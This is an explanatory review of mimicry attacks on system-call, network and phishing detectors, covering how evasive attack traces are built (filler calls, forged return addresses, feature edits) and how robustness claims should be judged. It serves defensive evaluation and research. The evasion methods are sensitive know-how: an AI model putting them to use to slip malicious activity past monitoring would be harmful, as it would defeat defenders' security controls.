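# Mimicry attacks and functionality preservation: judging robustness claims for intrusion and phishing detectors

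## Intrusion detectors, evasion and what a robustness claim says

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when activity looks like an attack. Many of these systems contain a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into harmless and malicious. So do many detectors of phishing, the web pages and emails that imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. In a mimicry attack, the attacker alters an attack until the detector classifies it as normal behaviour. The altered attack must still do the harm it was made to do, a requirement called functionality preservation.

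Researchers who report that they evaded a detector, or that a detector resists evasion, do not always check whether the modified attack still works. How much this omission damages their results depends on which claim they make.

### What the detectors monitor

A host-based detector monitors a single computer, such as the programs running on it and the files they open. A network-based detector monitors activity across a network, usually the traffic between machines. Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, list two more types, wireless monitoring and network behaviour analysis. The guide was a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which retired it in 2022.

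Detectors also differ in what they compare the activity with. A signature detector (older papers write "misuse detection") looks for matches to descriptions of known attacks. An anomaly detector flags departures from a model of normal activity. Inoue and Somayaji (2006) point out in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that an anomaly detector can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but that it needs training, ideally on the system it will protect, and raises false alarms when people legitimately change how they use that system. Classifiers that learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal activity fall between the two types.

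*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) argues that designers of anomaly detectors can tolerate misses more easily than false alarms, because each added layer of defence can catch intruders that the others miss but also contributes its own false alarms. If an intruder has to pass three layers, and each independently misses one intruder in ten, together they miss one in a thousand. This calculation no longer holds if an attacker shapes one attack to pass all the layers, because their misses are then not independent.

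### The Forrest detector

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced the host-based anomaly detector that most early research on mimicry attacks targeted. The detector monitors system calls, which are requests from a running program to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file, read from it or start another process. A program that makes no system calls can do little damage, so the calls are worth recording. Forrest and colleagues monitored privileged Unix programs, which run with an administrator's rights, and recorded only the order of the calls, ignoring their timing and arguments (which file, which address).

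The detector learns by sliding a short window along the list of calls from normal runs. The 1996 version stores pairs of calls rather than whole windows, recording for each call which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. It then slides the same window along a new run and counts the pairs that did not occur in the normal runs. In Forrest and colleagues' worked example, the window covers four calls and the normal run has eight. Replacing one call produces four new pairs out of a possible 18, a mismatch rate of 22%.

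The 1998 version, which is what most later papers mean by the Forrest detector, stores exact windows. Hofmeyr and colleagues illustrate it with a run of seven calls and a window of three, which yields four distinct windows. If one call is changed, two of the five windows in the new run don't match any stored window.

The difference affects both false alarms and mimicry. Inoue and Somayaji compared the two versions in the NYS Cyber Security Conference's *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Symposium on Information Assurance* (2007), using recorded calls from real programs. On 12 days of test data from a name server, with a window of six, the pair version raised 3 false alarms and the exact version 106. The pair version raised fewer because it is more permissive. After the same training, it accepted about 9.4 million different sequences as normal, most of which had never occurred, while the exact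 version accepted 958. An attacker therefore has more sequences available for disguising an attack as normal behavior.

Forrest and colleagues tested the detector on attacks that made no attempt to hide. They built a profile of the mail program sendmail from 112 specially written messages, which generated over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs. Further normal runs produced essentially no mismatches, while successful intrusions through sendmail and a printing program produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2% with a window of six. The intrusions were therefore distinguishable from normal runs, but the lowest rates were only slightly above normal, and the experimenters reported counts without setting an alarm threshold. They expected to miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, or one who seizes a file in the instant before a privileged program restricts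 access to it, because both make ordinary calls.

Early experiments found that the detector needed a window of at least six calls to catch every intrusion in the original data. Tan and Maxion replicated this finding in *Why 6?* (2002) and explained that the shortest new sequence in one of the intrusions was six calls long. With a shorter window setting, every window in that intrusion was familiar, so the detector missed it. More generally, if every window of a given length in an attack is familiar, the detector misses the attack at that length and at any shorter one. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could construct such a mimicry attack.

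### From real objects to features

The Forrest detector compares lists of calls directly. Most learned classifiers need numbers, so the designer first writes a procedure that turns each object into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. For a traffic flow (the packets exchanged in one connection), the features might be its duration, packet count and byte count. For a web page, they might be the length of its address, the number of forms on it and the share of its links that lead to other sites. The classifier uses the features to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

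*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard vocabulary and a formal account of the constraints on real evasive objects. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs, packets and pages. The feature space is the set of lists that the classifier receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ takes each object $z$ to its list $x = \varphi(z)$. In most security settings, this mapping is not invertible. Many objects share the same list, and many lists correspond to no object at all. For example, no real flow consists of ten packets and three bytes. An experimenter who edits a list directly can therefore easily produce an input that no attacker could send.

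Evasion at test time means that the classifier has finished learning and the attacker changes only the input. (An attacker who tampers with the training data is poisoning the classifier, a separate subject.) Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper that dates from 2013, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

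Here $x_0$ is the original malicious sample, $\hat{g}$ is the attacker's estimate of the classifier's maliciousness score, and $d_{\max}$ limits how far the sample may move. They then added a term, called the mimicry component, that pulls the sample towards known legitimate examples. They did this because a classifier's score is more or less arbitrary far from any training data, so a low estimated score there may not carry over to the real detector. Resembling legitimate samples is safer for the attacker but requires more changes.

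The hat on $\hat{g}$ stands for what the attacker does not know. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes three levels:

- Full knowledge ("white-box"): the attacker has the training data, the design of the model and its settings.
- Partial knowledge ("gray-box"): the attacker has some of this, for instance the list of features but not the trained model. The usual approach is to train a substitute on similar data and attack that.
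- Query-only ("black-box"): the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Evasion is more alarming when the attacker could only query the detector than when the attacker had full knowledge of it. But resisting an attacker with full knowledge is stronger evidence of robustness, because a detector that does so should also withstand a weaker attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that withstanding a weaker attacker does not imply withstanding a stronger one.

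### Why a limit on size suits images and not traffic

Researchers usually measure resistance by robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. To compute it, an experimenter has to decide which altered inputs count. Image researchers settled on small changes, commonly requiring that no pixel change by more than some amount $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues state the assumption behind this rule, which is that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so a classifier whose output changes must be wrong. With this limit, the experimenter doesn't need a person to check each altered picture.

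Even for images, these measures match human perception only loosely. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by these measures, though people barely notice it. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would need altered inputs to be indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling case.

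The assumption that attackers make only small changes fits programs and traffic even less well. A malware victim never compares the new file with an old one. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would keep to small edits of an existing sample, let alone edits that are small in the defender's features. Some viruses already encrypt their contents and vary the decryption code, which changes the file greatly without changing its effect. An attacker may therefore lose nothing by making a large change.

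A small change to a feature may be impossible. A feature that records yes or no as 1 or 0 cannot change by 0.01. A packet count changes only in whole packets, and the average packet size cannot change unless the packet count or the byte count does. According to Biggio and colleagues, an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF file, and adding content may change several features at once.

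A better argument for a distance limit in security work, which Biggio and colleagues also make, is that distance can represent the attacker's effort. For example, a spammer who replaces too many words loses the message. This argument is sensible where someone has checked that distance tracks effort, but a limit borrowed from images comes without that check.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on the size of a change match real threats poorly, but they defend them as a first test, arguing that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is hard to dispute for images, because a slightly altered picture is still a picture that somebody could submit. The argument does not carry over to flow records, because the alteration that fooled the classifier may be one that no traffic can produce. NIST cites two studies of network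 and phishing detectors in which methods developed for continuous data, such as images, produced infeasible examples.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still uses a standard one-step image attack to compare several classifiers, with changes limited to $\epsilon = 0.01$. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the best accuracy on unaltered data, 99.98%, but lost 73 points under attack. A convolutional neural network kept 95.48%. These results are good evidence that accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. They are much weaker evidence about which detector a real intruder could evade more easily, because limiting the size of the changes does not ensure that any real traffic matches the altered records.

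### Two kinds of claim

A vulnerability claim is that an attacker can evade a detector, and one good example proves it. A robustness claim is that the detector resists evasion by a stated class of attacker, which no number of examples can prove. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing falls far short of showing this, since a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. The evidence for robustness is that serious attacks fail, above all adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack by the same class of attacker could lower it but none could raise it.

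Past failures are a good reason to be suspicious of robustness claims. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three later papers had shown to be less robust than first reported, and NIST still describes a history of defences that passed weak tests but failed stronger ones.

A robustness claim also needs to define the class of attacker by what they want, know and can change, or nobody can refute it. If a designer claims that a file detector resists attackers who can only add content, evading it by deleting content shows that the claim is of limited use, but does not refute it.

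Functionality preservation affects vulnerability and robustness claims differently. If a classifier fails on an altered input that demonstrably still works, the vulnerability claim is stronger, because nobody can object that the input was harmless or could not exist. If the classifier correctly handles the altered inputs, the benefit to the robustness claim is less clear. The test no longer penalizes the classifier for failing on impossible inputs, but experimenters usually generate working inputs from a short list of permitted edits, and real attackers are not confined to that list. Functionality preservation may therefore make the robustness claim more credible, or it may only shift the attacker's search to edits that nobody tried.

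A reader can judge a robustness claim by first identifying what the altered attack had to preserve, then comparing the test inputs with those an attacker can produce. For a network detector, this means checking that altered records correspond to real traffic. For a phishing detector, it means checking whether the altered page still deceives people and what the attacker gives up by altering it. For a host detector, the reader can look for a test against attacks designed to evade that detector. If the designers relied on hardening, which means training the classifier on evasive inputs, the reader can check whether the benefit holds against working malware. It is worth estimating how much of a threat the evasion results represent, and what functionality preservation has added to the claim, only after these checks.

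## Defining what the attack must preserve

An experimenter must decide what counts as working before checking whether an altered attack still works. Wagner and Soto (2002) made that decision an explicit part of their method in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. At the time, designers often tested detectors against popular attacks. Wagner and Soto asked what an attacker could do after studying the detector, and they turned this into a question about two sets that a program can answer by exhaustive search.

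### Two sets of traces

A trace is the list of system calls that a program makes, in order. If $\Sigma^*$ stands for all possible traces, the two sets are:

$$A = \{T \in \Sigma^* : \text{the detector raises no alarm on } T\}$$

$$M = \{T \in \Sigma^* : T \text{ achieves the attacker's goal}\}$$

A mimicry attack exists exactly when $A \cap M \neq \emptyset$. Any trace in both sets does the harm and raises no alarm. Functionality preservation requires the altered trace to lie in $M$. An experimenter who checks only that the detector stays silent has tested membership in $A$ but not in $M$, and many traces in $A$ raise no alarm because they are harmless. The definition does not depend on system calls, so it applies equally to detectors that monitor provenance graphs.

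Both sets are usually infinite, so nobody can compare them by listing their members. Wagner and Soto instead described each set with a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states that reads a trace one call at a time. Each call moves the machine to another state by a fixed rule, and its final state determines whether it accepts the trace.

The Forrest detector fits this description well. With a window of six calls, only the previous five calls determine whether the next one completes an unfamiliar window. The machine therefore needs one state for each run of five calls, plus an alarm state that it never leaves. Some versions of the detector tolerate a few mismatches before raising an alarm, so the machine must also keep track of mismatches. For a version that looks at mismatches among the last 20 windows, Wagner and Soto calculated that this multiplies the number of states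 by 60,460, which makes the machine much larger but still finite.

Describing $M$ is harder, because harm depends on what happens to the computer and not on the names of the calls. Wagner and Soto started from one known attack and put into $M$ every trace that contains the attack's calls in the right order, with any number of filler calls in between. A filler call is one that makes no difference to the attacker's goal. A machine that recognizes this set only has to track how many of the attack's steps have happened. Wagner and Soto concluded that almost any system call can serve as filler, which makes $M$ very large even though its machine is small.

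To find the overlap, a program runs the two machines side by side. Each combined state pairs a state of the detector's machine with a state of the attack's machine, and the program looks for a route from the start to a combined state in which the attack is complete and no alarm has gone off. It needs to visit each combined state only once, so the work depends on the number of states rather than the number of traces. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the detector's machine had a few thousand states, the attack's machine had about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second.

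If the search finds nothing, no trace in $M$ evades the detector, whatever its length. Such a proof is required for a robustness claim, but it covers only the traces included in the definition of $M$.

### A toy detector

Suppose letters stand for system calls and the detector uses a window of two. It has recorded the pairs *ab* and *bc* in normal runs. The attacker's goal requires *a* and later *c*, and *b* is harmless filler. Then $M$ consists of the traces of the form $b^*ab^*cb^*$, where $b^*$ means zero or more *b*s.

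The trace *ac* achieves the goal, but the detector rejects it because the pair *ac* is unfamiliar. The trace *abc* also achieves the goal, and the detector accepts it because both its pairs, *ab* and *bc*, are familiar. The search finds *abc* by recording the last letter and the number of goal steps completed. After *a*, one step is complete. Adding *c* next would raise the alarm, but the search can add *b* and then *c* without raising it, which completes the second step.

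Now suppose the normal pairs are *ab* and *bd*. The detector allows only *b* after *a*, only *d* after *b*, and nothing after *d*. No accepted trace has a *c* anywhere after an *a*, so adding filler doesn't help and the overlap is empty. But if *d* serves the attacker's goal as well as *c* does, *abd* also belongs to $M$, and the detector accepts it.

| Normal pairs | What achieves the goal | Undetected attack |
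|---|---|---|
| *ab*, *bc* | *a*, later *c* | *abc* |
| *ab*, *bd* | *a*, later *c* | none |
| *ab*, *bd* | *a*, later *c* or *d* | *abd* |

The last two rows describe the same detector with the same training. Only the definition of success differs.

### The experiment on pH

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, a descendant of the Forrest detector. pH stores pairs of calls, and it slows a suspicious program down as well as raising an alarm. They chose it because it was the only such detector whose working source code they could download. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from wuftpd, a file-transfer (FTP) server. Then they picked a published attack on wuftpd, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected the unmodified attack.

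The first search found no undetected variant because three of the calls in the original attack were unreachable. As with *c* in the second row of the table, no filler could create a sequence of familiar windows that led to them.

Wagner and Soto then reconsidered the attacker's goal. The original attack gave the intruder an interactive session with administrator rights. They argued that an intruder might be just as happy to add an administrator account for later use, which did not require any of the three unreachable calls. With $M$ redefined, the second search found a trace with zero mismatches. Once the software existed, finding the trace took a few hours of trial and error.

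The trace produced zero mismatches, so it would pass at any alarm threshold. This is a stronger result than they needed, because pH tolerates occasional mismatches. They also ran the trace through the stricter exact-window version of the detector, and it passed there too.

After the first search, someone could truthfully have reported that an exhaustive search found no way to hide this attack from pH. Readers might easily have concluded that pH protects the server against intruders who break in this way. The detector, its training and the server were the same in both searches. A claim that no attack exists always depends on the definition of $M$, and readers who don't know that definition cannot tell what the claim rules out.

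Errors in the definition affect the two kinds of claim in opposite directions. Suppose the experimenter's set $M'$ omits some traces that would satisfy a real attacker, so that $M' \subset M$. If $A$ overlaps with $M'$, it also overlaps with $M$, and the vulnerability claim holds. If $A$ does not overlap with $M'$, it may still overlap with the omitted part of $M$, so the robustness claim does not follow. If $M'$ is instead too broad and includes traces that would fail in practice, an undetected trace may not be a working attack, so the vulnerability claim does not follow, but an empty overlap is good evidence of robustness.

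Wagner and Soto reasoned similarly about $A$. An attacker does not need the detector's full record of normal behaviour, because any trace that counts as normal under part of the record also counts as normal under the full record. They expected computers with the same operating system and settings to have similar records, so an attacker could study a few and keep only the behaviour those records shared.

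Wagner and Soto changed the attack's goal after a search failed. That is a fair objection to the claim that an attacker can hide this particular attack from pH, and they concede that an example without such changes would have been more convincing. The objection has much less force against the claim that someone who has taken over the server can do comparable harm undetected, because real attackers don't have to end the attack the way the script's author did.

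### The limits of the 2002 evidence

Wagner and Soto never built the modified attack or ran it against a computer protected by pH. They showed by direct test that the trace belongs to $A$, but they only inferred that it belongs to $M$ from what each call does. The inference is plausible, but no one observed the harm, so this founding example of a mimicry attack is incomplete by the standard of functionality preservation.

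They acknowledge other limits. They tested one attack on one program, with one detector and one operating system in its default configuration. They considered this enough to show that a risk exists but not how large it is. They did not measure how much skill or effort the attack requires, or how accurately an attacker can predict the detector's record of normal behaviour on someone else's computer. They also did not estimate how many vulnerabilities give an attacker enough control, and enough room for injected code, to carry out a long disguised sequence.

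Training only on large downloads probably worked in pH's favour, because it narrowed the range of behaviour treated as normal. A server that people also use for uploads, failed logins and mistyped commands would produce a larger set of familiar windows, and a larger $A$ can only help the attacker.

*Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* (Tan, Killourhy and Maxion, 2002) provided independent support the same year. Tan and colleagues identified an anomaly detector's blind spot, then altered common attacks to fit it. For the Forrest detector, that meant attacks made up entirely of familiar windows, as Tan and Maxion had explained. According to a later account by Kayacık, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, in *Evolutionary Computation as an Artificial Attacker*, Tan and colleagues too changed what the attack did before disguising it, modifying it by hand so that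 it altered the ownership of a critical file.

Wagner and Soto considered Tan and colleagues' treatment much more thorough than earlier work and found that its results agreed with their own. The two groups used different methods and reached the same conclusion about the same family of detectors, so the result is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one FTP server.

### The break-in

Before an attacker can issue disguised system calls, they have to take control of the program. Wagner and Soto assumed that this happens silently, because a buffer overflow, which overwrites a program's memory by sending more data than it has reserved space for, changes which instructions run next without itself making a system call. Their search therefore covered only the calls made after the attacker gained control.

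Kayacık and colleagues tested this assumption on published attacks against four Linux programs: traceroute (which maps network routes), restore (which recovers backups), the file-sharing service samba, and an FTP server. They called the system calls a program makes while the attacker is still trying to gain control the "preamble", and everything after that the "exploit". For each program, they found an exploit that the exact-window detector accepted in full, and then they counted the preamble as well.

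| Program | Calls in the break-in | Unfamiliar windows, exploit alone | Unfamiliar windows, whole attack | Delay that pH would impose on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traceroute | 53 | 0% | 2.6% | about 1 second |
| restore | 1,425 | 0% | 73.5% | $10^{38}$ seconds |
| samba | 3,868 | 0% | 3.5% | $10^{28}$ seconds |
| FTP server | 2,601 | 0% | 18.3% | $10^{31}$ seconds |

The enormous delays come from pH's rule for slowing programs down. If $n$ of the last 128 calls were anomalous, pH delays the next call by $0.01 \times 2^n$ seconds. With ten anomalous calls, the delay is about 10 seconds per call; with thirty, it is about four months. In three of the four cases, pH would have stalled the attack before the disguised part could finish.

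The set $M$ should contain whole attacks, including the break-in. If the break-in produces an unfamiliar window, a detector that tolerates no mismatches will raise an alarm whatever calls the attacker makes next. Whether a more tolerant detector catches the attack depends on how many unfamiliar windows the break-in produces and how close together they are.

The result for the FTP server bears directly on the 2002 experiment, because Wagner and Soto used an earlier version of the same server. About 19% of the windows in its break-in had not appeared in the exact-window detector's training data. This makes their assumption of a silent break-in doubtful for that server, although the training and the operating system also differed between the two experiments. The assumption was nearly right for traceroute, where the break-in was short and pH would have delayed the attack by only about a second.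 How much protection a defender gets from noisy break-ins therefore depends on which vulnerabilities the attacker can find.

A legitimate program can also trigger pH's delays when it does something for the first time. Kayacık and colleagues say this needs further investigation before anyone uses the delays in practice.

An attack's anomaly rate is the share of its windows that are unfamiliar, so a longer exploit lowers the rate even when the break-in has just as many unfamiliar windows. Kayacık and colleagues compared a search that had full access to the detector's internals with an evolutionary search that saw only the detector's output. On the exploit alone, the search with full access did clearly better, with 0% unfamiliar windows for every program, against 0.4% to 57% for the other search. For whole attacks, the evolutionary search had a lower rate on two programs and a higher rate on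 the other two. Kayacık and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attacker are about equally effective, but they also attribute the evolutionary search's low rates to its longer exploits. The whole-attack rates are therefore weak evidence that an attacker needs little knowledge of the detector.

They also defined $M$ rather loosely in their searches with inside knowledge, where a trace counted as successful if it contained three particular calls in the right order. The break-in figures are stronger evidence because they come from attacks that other people had published, which take control of real programs.

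### Making the accepted set smaller

If an attack exists when $A$ and $M$ overlap, a defender can try to shrink $A$. Wagner and Soto recommended this in 2002. They suggested that detectors check each call's arguments and whether the call failed, and that the record of normal behaviour be as small and precise as possible.

Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that also inspect the running program's memory. When a program makes a system call, its memory holds a list of return addresses that show which parts of the program led to the call. Injected code would normally leave the wrong addresses. Gao and colleagues note that a detector that uses more of this information, or remembers more history, accepts a subset of the traces it accepted before. So $A$ shrinks, which can only reduce the attacker's options.

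They then showed that an attacker can forge the return addresses, a possibility that the researchers who first proposed checking them had largely overlooked. The injected code must contain the false addresses, which makes it considerably larger. Because the space for injected code is often small, the added size alone may make some vulnerabilities impossible to exploit. This helps the defender but does not close the gap. Gao and colleagues also assumed that the detector had seen all normal behaviour during training. Without that assumption, every reduction of $A$ risks excluding legitimate behaviour, and they did not measure the false alarms that would follow.

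A detector that records only the order of system calls ignores their arguments, so it can't distinguish opening a harmless file from opening the password file. In *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues built a detector that examines the arguments and ignores the order. For each type of call, it learns the usual length, character mix and structure of the text arguments, and whether they come from a small set of fixed values. It combines assessments of these four properties into a probability that the call is anomalous.

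On a standard set of recorded attacks from 1999, this detector found all 25 buffer overflow attacks and raised 39 false alarms, while the sequence method missed three of the attacks and raised 208. The detector did well at ordinary detection, but its results are not evidence that it resists mimicry, because nobody had designed those attacks to imitate normal arguments.

To address mimicry, Mutz and colleagues tested their detector on another attack on wuftpd. They believed it was the attack Wagner and Soto had disguised, although Wagner and Soto name a different script. The detector flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because an argument contained binary data unlike anything in training. They argue that Wagner and Soto's 2002 disguise would not have hidden any of these calls, because the detector judges each call separately and inserting others around it makes no difference. They did not run a disguised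 version, but their reasoning is sound for the 2002 disguise. Most of the flagged calls came from the attack repeatedly probing the server for settings that would work. This probing appears to be part of the break-in, and the disguise altered only what came afterwards.

Mutz and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a sequence detector, so that an attacker has to satisfy both. They do not claim that their own detector is immune to attacks that imitate normal arguments. An attack on the combination has to lie in $A_1 \cap A_2 \cap M$, which is no larger than either $A_1 \cap M$ or $A_2 \cap M$ and may be much smaller.

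Kayacık and colleagues provide some evidence for this idea, though with a different second detector. They included a neural network whose input was the frequency of each call, not the order. The exploits their informed search built against the four order-based detectors all scored 100% anomalous on the neural network. An attack built with knowledge of one detector may therefore be easy to detect with another.

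An attacker who studies the neural network instead can sometimes do better. One exploit for restore, built against the neural network, had an anomaly rate of 0.22% on that detector and below 0.1% on three of the order-based detectors. But the exploit was 167,207 calls long, so even these rates meant a substantial number of anomalies. They were also close enough together that pH would have frozen the program for longer than the age of the universe.

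*A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) responded to argument checking with a kind of attack that stays inside a running program and interferes with the data passing through it. The paper considered monitors that have complete information about argument values and the relationships between arguments, but do not examine the data a program reads and writes. The attack cannot give the intruder an interactive session with an administrator's rights. It can steal financial information from a web server or impersonate the server to its visitors, and Parampalli and colleagues argue that this is enough for criminals who want money. An experimenter who defined success as obtaining an administrator's session would have recorded these attacks as failures.

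## Comparing the inputs tested with the inputs an attacker can produce

Besides defining success, an experimenter decides which edits to allow, how to check that the altered object still works, and whether it must get past a human analyst or a cleaning step that runs before the classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues organised these decisions into a framework that researchers were still citing in late 2026. The framework helps a reader compare the inputs tested with the inputs an attacker can produce.

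### Four constraints on a real attack

Suppose an attacker starts with a malicious object $z$, such as a program or a web page, and alters it to get $z'$. Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on $z'$:

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. Someone altering an image can set any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. Someone altering a program may be able to add instructions but not remove them safely.
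- Preserved semantics means that the object still behaves as it should. For malware this is functionality preservation, and it corresponds to membership in Wagner and Soto's set $M$.
- Plausibility means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one. Software can rarely judge this, so researchers often ask people.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the alteration survives whatever happens to the object before classification, such as compression of an image or removal of unused code from a program.

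Let $V(z)$ be the set of altered versions that satisfy all four constraints. A problem-space attack edits the real object and searches for a version in $V(z)$ that the classifier labels harmless. A constrained feature-space attack edits the list of features $x$ directly, under a set of rules $\Omega$ meant to keep the values possible, such as a rule that a count can only rise.

Plausibility and robustness to preprocessing do not always limit real attackers. Many malware victims never inspect the file, so it need not look plausible. The formal definition of robustness to preprocessing requires the cleaning step to leave the altered object unchanged, but an attacker only needs the classifier to label the cleaned object harmless. An experimenter who enforces these constraints strictly may therefore exclude inputs that a real attacker could use. An attack that succeeds under strict constraints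 is more convincing evidence of a weakness, but if it fails, the detector may still be vulnerable to the excluded inputs.

### What "preserved" can mean

Ideally, an experimenter would prove that $z$ and $z'$ behave identically. For programs, this problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. For any program $P$, we can build a new program that runs $P$ with its output hidden and then does exactly what some piece of malware does. The new program behaves like the malware if $P$ finishes, and it never reaches the harmful part if $P$ runs forever. If such a procedure existed, using it to compare the new program with the malware would reveal whether $P$ finishes, so it cannot exist.

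This does not rule out proofs in particular cases. Someone can often prove that one specific edit is harmless to a program, and Wagner and Soto could search their sets exhaustively because they had described them with finite-state machines. But an experimenter with thousands of altered programs usually has to rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preservation relative to a suite of tests $\Upsilon$:

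$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

The double brackets stand for the behaviour that the test brings out. "Preserved" means "passed these tests", and the tests vary widely in what they check. Some experimenters check only that an altered app installs. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran each original Android app and its altered version on a phone for four minutes. They then checked for crashes and for whether the altered version's record included the functions that the original had called.

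Even that test can give wrong results. Malware that waits an hour before acting could pass even if the alteration had broken it, and an altered app that does the same harm through different functions would fail.

### From an edited list back to a real object

An attacker who has found a list of features that evades detection still needs an object that produces it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It largely does not arise for images, because an attacker can trace how each pixel affects the classifier's score and change the pixels accordingly. For software, an attacker usually cannot trace effects through the feature computation in this way, or calculate a program directly from the features. *REPLICANT* (2026), on malware detectors, attributes the difficulty to information lost when the features are computed.

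A toy phishing detector illustrates the problem. It uses two features of a page: the number of links $L$, and the share $S$ of those links that lead to other sites. It flags the page as phishing when this score is positive:

$$f = 10S + 0.2L - 7.9$$

The original page has 10 links, 8 of them to other sites, so $S = 0.8$ and the score is 2.1. Evasion is easy in the feature space, where lowering $S$ to 0.5 and leaving $L$ at 10 reduces the score to −0.9.

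Now suppose that the attacker can only add links within the page's own site. The 8 outside links stay, so getting $S$ down to 0.5 takes 16 links in total. The real page has the features (16, 0.5), not (10, 0.5), and its score is 0.3. The detector still flags it. The six extra links are what Pierazzi and colleagues call a side-effect feature, a change that the attacker did not want but could not avoid in making a valid object. In their notation, the features of the altered object are

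$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ is the intended change, here (0, −0.3), and $\eta$ is the side effect, here (6, 0).

Adding more links does not help this attacker, because the score reaches its minimum of 0.1 at 20 links and then rises again. The edited list evades the detector, but no page this attacker can make does.

Side effects can also help an attacker. If the toy detector treated pages with many links as less suspicious, the six extra links would have lowered the score further. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two situations. When an attacker seeks the lowest possible score, a real object can never score lower than the best list that the rules permit. When an attacker stops as soon as the classifier's decision changes, the side effects may push the score either way, and nobody can generally predict which.

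### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two theorems that connect the spaces. In both, $f < 0$ means that the classifier labels the input harmless, and $\delta \models \Omega$ means that the change $\delta$ satisfies the rules $\Omega$.

The first theorem gives a necessary condition. A real evasive object can exist only if a permitted edit of the features also evades:

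$$\exists z' \in V(z): f(\varphi(z')) < 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists \delta \models \Omega: f(x + \delta) < 0$$

The proof starts with a valid object that evades the detector. Its features differ from the original's by some amount $\delta$. Because the rules $\Omega$ come from the constraints on real objects, they must permit $\delta$, so $\delta$ is a permitted edit that evades the detector.

The proof assumes that $\Omega$ permits every change that a valid alteration could cause. An experimenter who limits each feature to a change of 0.01, or freezes some features for convenience, may break this assumption. If that happens, the theorem no longer applies, so finding no evasive list does not rule out an evasive object.

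A sufficient condition requires an evasive edit to exist and also requires that the attacker can turn every permitted edit into a valid object:

$$\forall \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists z' \in V(z): \varphi(z') = x + \delta$$

This assumes there are no unavoidable side effects, which is realistic for digital images, where an attacker can change each pixel independently. The assumption fails for the toy page, and Pierazzi and colleagues expect it to fail for software in general. If it holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

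The sufficient condition is stronger than it logically needs to be, since one real evasive object would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues use the stronger condition because an attacker may not know how to make that particular object. A detector may still be easy to evade when the condition is not met, so a designer cannot cite an unmet condition as evidence of robustness.

### When a test result is a bound

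The necessary condition is a special case of a general argument about sets. Let $T$ be the inputs an experimenter includes in a test and $R$ the inputs a real attacker can produce, both described by their features. Suppose a detector catches 100 malicious samples in their original form, and the test finds evasive versions of 20. The other 80 resist, so resistance in the test is 80%.

If $T$ contains $R$ and the search is exhaustive, no input in $T$ evades the detector for those 80 samples, so no input in $R$ does either. Resistance to the real attacker is therefore at least 80%, and it could be as high as 100% because the 20 evasions might all be impossible in practice.

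If $T$ lies inside $R$, the attacker can produce every evasion the test found, so at least 20 samples are vulnerable. The attacker may also have other inputs that evade the detector for some or all of the remaining 80, so resistance is at most 80% and could be zero.

If the two sets only partly overlap, neither conclusion follows. An attacker may be unable to produce the 20 evasions, and the detector may miss versions of the other 80 samples that an attacker can produce but the test left out.

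An incomplete search changes the first case most. When a search tries only some of $T$ and finds no evasive version of a sample, one may still exist. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a given attack may find several evasive variants of one piece of malware and none of another. The 80% is therefore no longer a lower bound, and because the attacker may be unable to produce the 20 evasions, nothing certain about the real attacker follows from the result. If $T$ lies inside $R$, the attacker can produce all 20 evasions and 80% is still an upper bound, though a better search might lower it.

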